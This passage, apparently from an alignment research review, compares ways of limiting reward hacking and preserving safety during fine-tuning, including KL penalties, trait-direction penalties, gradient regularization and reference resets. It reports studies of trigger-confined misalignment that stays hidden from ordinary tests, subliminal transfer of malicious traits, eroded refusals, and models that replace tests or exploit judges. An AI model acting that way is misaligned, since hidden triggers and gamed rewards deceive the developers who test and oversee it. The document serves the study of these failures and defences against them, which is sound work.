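A penalty on one context can also hide bad behaviour in another. Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice, always with a trigger phrase as the system prompt. Without the penalty, its answers to general questions were misaligned 61.4% of the time with the trigger and 41.5% without it, averaged over four triggers. With the penalty, the rates were 62.7% and 3.1%. They count this as a success because they wanted to confine the behaviour to the trigger, but a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see an almost harmless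 model.

For deep safety, developers could reverse the arrangement by training the model to recover after harmful prefixes and applying the KL penalty on ordinary requests, similar to how Qi and colleagues used copied answers. The choice of ordinary requests matters because the SAVeR² model kept its general reasoning ability but refused nearly half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

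### A KL penalty on a small set of safe examples

Developers can also measure divergence on a small set of examples of good behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using such a set. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to stop the harmfulness from spreading to other subjects.

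Adding the examples to the training data did not help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty towards the original model, computed only on the examples, gave one of the two best trade-offs. DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers did about as well. Both beat methods that constrained the model's internal representations or restricted which weights could change.

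The KL penalty may have an advantage over plain training on the 300 sample answers because it compares whole next-token distributions. A model can fit the answers by memorizing them, and Azarbal and colleagues did see overfitting, whereas keeping all its predictions unchanged on the same prompts is a stricter requirement. If the answers had come from the original model, training on enough of them would have had nearly the same effect as a KL penalty, as it did in Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

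A second experiment used a small Gemma model trained on questions about greatest common divisors. The users in the training data always proposed correct answers, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that would affect the safe examples, worked best. The KL penalty also looked promising, but the results varied widely over six runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

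The examples mainly protected subjects close to their own. Correcting users' mistakes about capital cities did little to stop the model from agreeing with wrong greatest common divisors. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped it. A KL penalty computed on ordinary conversations therefore probably wouldn't preserve a model's behaviour after harmful prefixes, which differ from ordinary conversation much more than one school subject differs from another.

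### Penalizing movement in one direction

If developers know which trait they want to avoid, they can penalize only movement towards it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on contaminated training data in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. A model instructed to behave maliciously writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any visible trace of the instruction. Another copy of the model, trained only on these numbers, then becomes more malicious in ordinary conversation.

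To track this, they score a fixed set of answers under the current model and the original. They combine the changes in log-probability into a single number m, using weights that separate malicious instructions from neutral ones. The training loss then gains the term

$$\lambda\, \max\left(0,\ |m| - \tau\right)^2$$

where τ is roughly the normal variation in m, so small movements incur no penalty. Other changes in the model's behaviour incur none either, unless they happen to move m. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three runs. Task accuracy measures how well the model learned the number sequences.

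| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.6 | 99.9 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3 | 99.2 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 1.5 | 13.6 | 93.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
| Penalty on the trait direction | 6.5 | 99.9 |

The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers at every step, but it also made the numbers harder to learn, because it penalized every change, not just the harmful one. The targeted penalty didn't make them harder to learn. Its misalignment rate varied by about 5 points between runs, so we can't rank it against the two strongest KL penalties on misalignment, but the difference in accuracy is much clearer.

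The method did less well on a Llama model trained on numbers that carried a preference for an animal, where the targeted penalty reduced task accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points. The method also requires developers to specify the trait in advance, which is difficult with reward hacking because models find exploits that nobody has thought of. These experiments did not use a reward, so they show how to contain a known side effect but not how to prevent overoptimization.

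A similar penalty can protect refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The models still detected harmful requests internally but refused fewer of them.

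Zhu and colleagues defined a safety direction as the average difference in hidden states between a stock refusal and a compliant opening, measured on 520 harmful requests. Penalizing squared movement along that direction brought the rates back to 10.0% and 11.3%. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare their method with a KL penalty. Several other models and datasets they tried didn't show the problem clearly enough to test the method.

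In the smaller model, the first version of the penalty covered layers 20 to 26. It cut movement in those layers almost to zero, but safety did not recover because later layers still moved. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 fixed this. A penalty on one measured direction is itself a proxy, and training can satisfy it while the unwanted change happens elsewhere. A KL penalty on outputs is harder to evade, at least on the prompts where developers measure it, because it responds to any change in what the model writes.

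The direction may also be a poor measure of safety depth. It comes from comparing a refusal with a short compliant opening, so it probably reflects the model's initial choice to refuse or comply better than its ability to reverse that choice later in the answer.

### Favouring flat optima

Gradient regularization limits reward hacking without specifying a trait or keeping the model near a reference. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that many hacks are sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score because its brackets are arranged in a particular way, but score almost the same answer much lower without them.

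Their argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so that responses a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy reward for two such responses differs by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the model form such a pair. The reward model's loss in predicting which of two responses people prefer then exceeds the loss of a perfect reward model by at least

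$$2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P$$

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013 nats, and it grows in proportion to P.

The remaining step connects these pairs to the model's weights. At a flat optimum, small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward. Ackermann and colleagues show that the upper limit on P is lower at flatter, wider optima. To steer training towards flat regions, they penalize the squared size of the reward gradient. They estimate the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and recomputing it. The second computation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

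The table compares this method with the KL penalty in the experiments described earlier. For the reward model, the figures are the percentage of comparisons won, and for the other two rewards, they are the percentage of correct GSM8K answers.

| Reward | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 27.6 | 29.2 |
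| Reward model | 3B | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule | 0.5B | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularization did better in every row, and the gains were largest with the language-model judge, the reward that was easiest to hack. With the rule, it also beat training without any penalty, by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. On the harder mathematics benchmark, unpenalized training lost accuracy on most groups of questions after step 250, while training with gradient regularization ended with higher accuracy than at step 250 in all five groups. Overall accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it.

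The theory supports these results only loosely. It assumes that responses vary continuously and follow a bell curve, whereas text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious distance between them. The true reward for a math answer isn't smooth either, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularization could favour flat regions where the proxy is wrong. For example, a model that earns a judge's maximum score on every answer is at a flat optimum, however bad its answers are, because the reward gradient compares the scores of sampled answers and is zero when they are all the same. Most of the models trained on direct-scoring judges in the earlier experiments ended up at or near that point. Gradient regularization might stop a model from getting there, but it would not help the model leave.

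Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples broke Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, so its safe behaviour occupied a narrow region of weights, at least in that direction. Training that favoured flat optima of a safety reward, where small weight changes barely affect the reward, might widen this region and make safety more durable. It would not by itself teach the model to recover from harmful prefixes, because the model's own samples rarely contain them.

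### Resetting the reference model

Another alternative keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current one. The exact solution shows what this does to the optimum. The first stage gives a model proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If that model becomes the reference, the second stage gives π_ref exp(2r/β), and after i stages the result is

$$\pi_i(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{i\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

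This is the optimum for a single stage with coefficient β/i. Four stages at β = 0.4 have the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.1, so resetting the reference should be just another way to loosen the penalty.

It worked better than that in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained models' summaries higher than a reference summary.

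| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference (%) | GRPO with resets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed value of β matched the result with resets, and neither did lowering β when the reward stopped rising. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, meaning a small gradient. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the language model's current outputs. Training past that point before resetting let each new stage start where the reward was more reliable.

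Resets did not always beat a fixed reference. In the later experiments with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, they won by 0.5 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but lost by 0.5 points for the 1.5-billion one and by 3.6 for the 3-billion one. A version for DPO gave little benefit. Still, the summarization results show that two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can differ greatly in how much they overoptimize, so β alone doesn't determine how much protection a model has.

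Resetting the reference between stages weakens the penalty's safety guarantee. If each stage stays within 0.02 nats of its own reference, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any behaviour to 10 percentage points per stage. After five stages, the total change could be 50 points, and the last stage's penalty would not count any safety lost in the first four. Developers who use resets would need to test safety before each one.

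### Safer references and penalties on outcomes

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, so a safer reference makes the same penalty more protective. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer 1 point more than a safe one, and β is 0.2. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the harmful answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, the optimal model gives them 89% of the time. A reference rate of 0.1% rises to 13%, and a rate of 0.01% rises to 1.5%. Making the reference safer therefore limits the damage from a flawed reward without changing β or further restricting useful learning.

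Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to get such a reference. Developers could also remove harmful material from the pretraining data. That would probably lower the base model's rate of harmful answers, but it might not teach recovery. A model learns to change course partway through a text only if it has seen texts that do so. Including such texts in the pretraining data could raise the base model's recovery rate and reduce the divergence that recovery training needs later.

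A reference model can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the original Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request with no system prompt, but accepted 76.1% when a system prompt told it to accept. A penalty that kept a model close to this reference under that system prompt would preserve the compliance. Wang and colleagues found the same problem after harmful prefixes, and got their largest improvement by correcting the reference there.

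Developers could also compute the penalty on outcomes instead of texts. In the programming task, the outcomes would be correct solutions, wrong solutions and attempts to replace the tests. If training gives the model a new coding style, the divergence between texts might be 200 nats, but the divergence between outcomes is zero as long as the share of each outcome stays the same. If the model replaces the tests every time and the reference model does so once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats on either measure. A penalty on outcomes would therefore oppose the exploit without penalizing the harmless change.

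The program that sorts responses into outcomes becomes another proxy, so a new exploit that it classifies as a correct solution would escape the penalty. For safety, the program would need to judge whether a response gives real help with a dangerous request, which existing classifiers do imperfectly.

These ideas also suggest a way to preserve deep safety once a model has it. Later reinforcement learning for some other purpose might lower the model's recovery rate after harmful prefixes from 90% to 1%. An ordinary KL penalty would do little to prevent this, even with the safer model as the reference, because the model so rarely reaches those prefixes. If developers supplied the prefixes and computed a second KL term there, the penalty would include the full divergence of about 2.2 nats. PACT came closest to this, but its reference was only shallowly safe.
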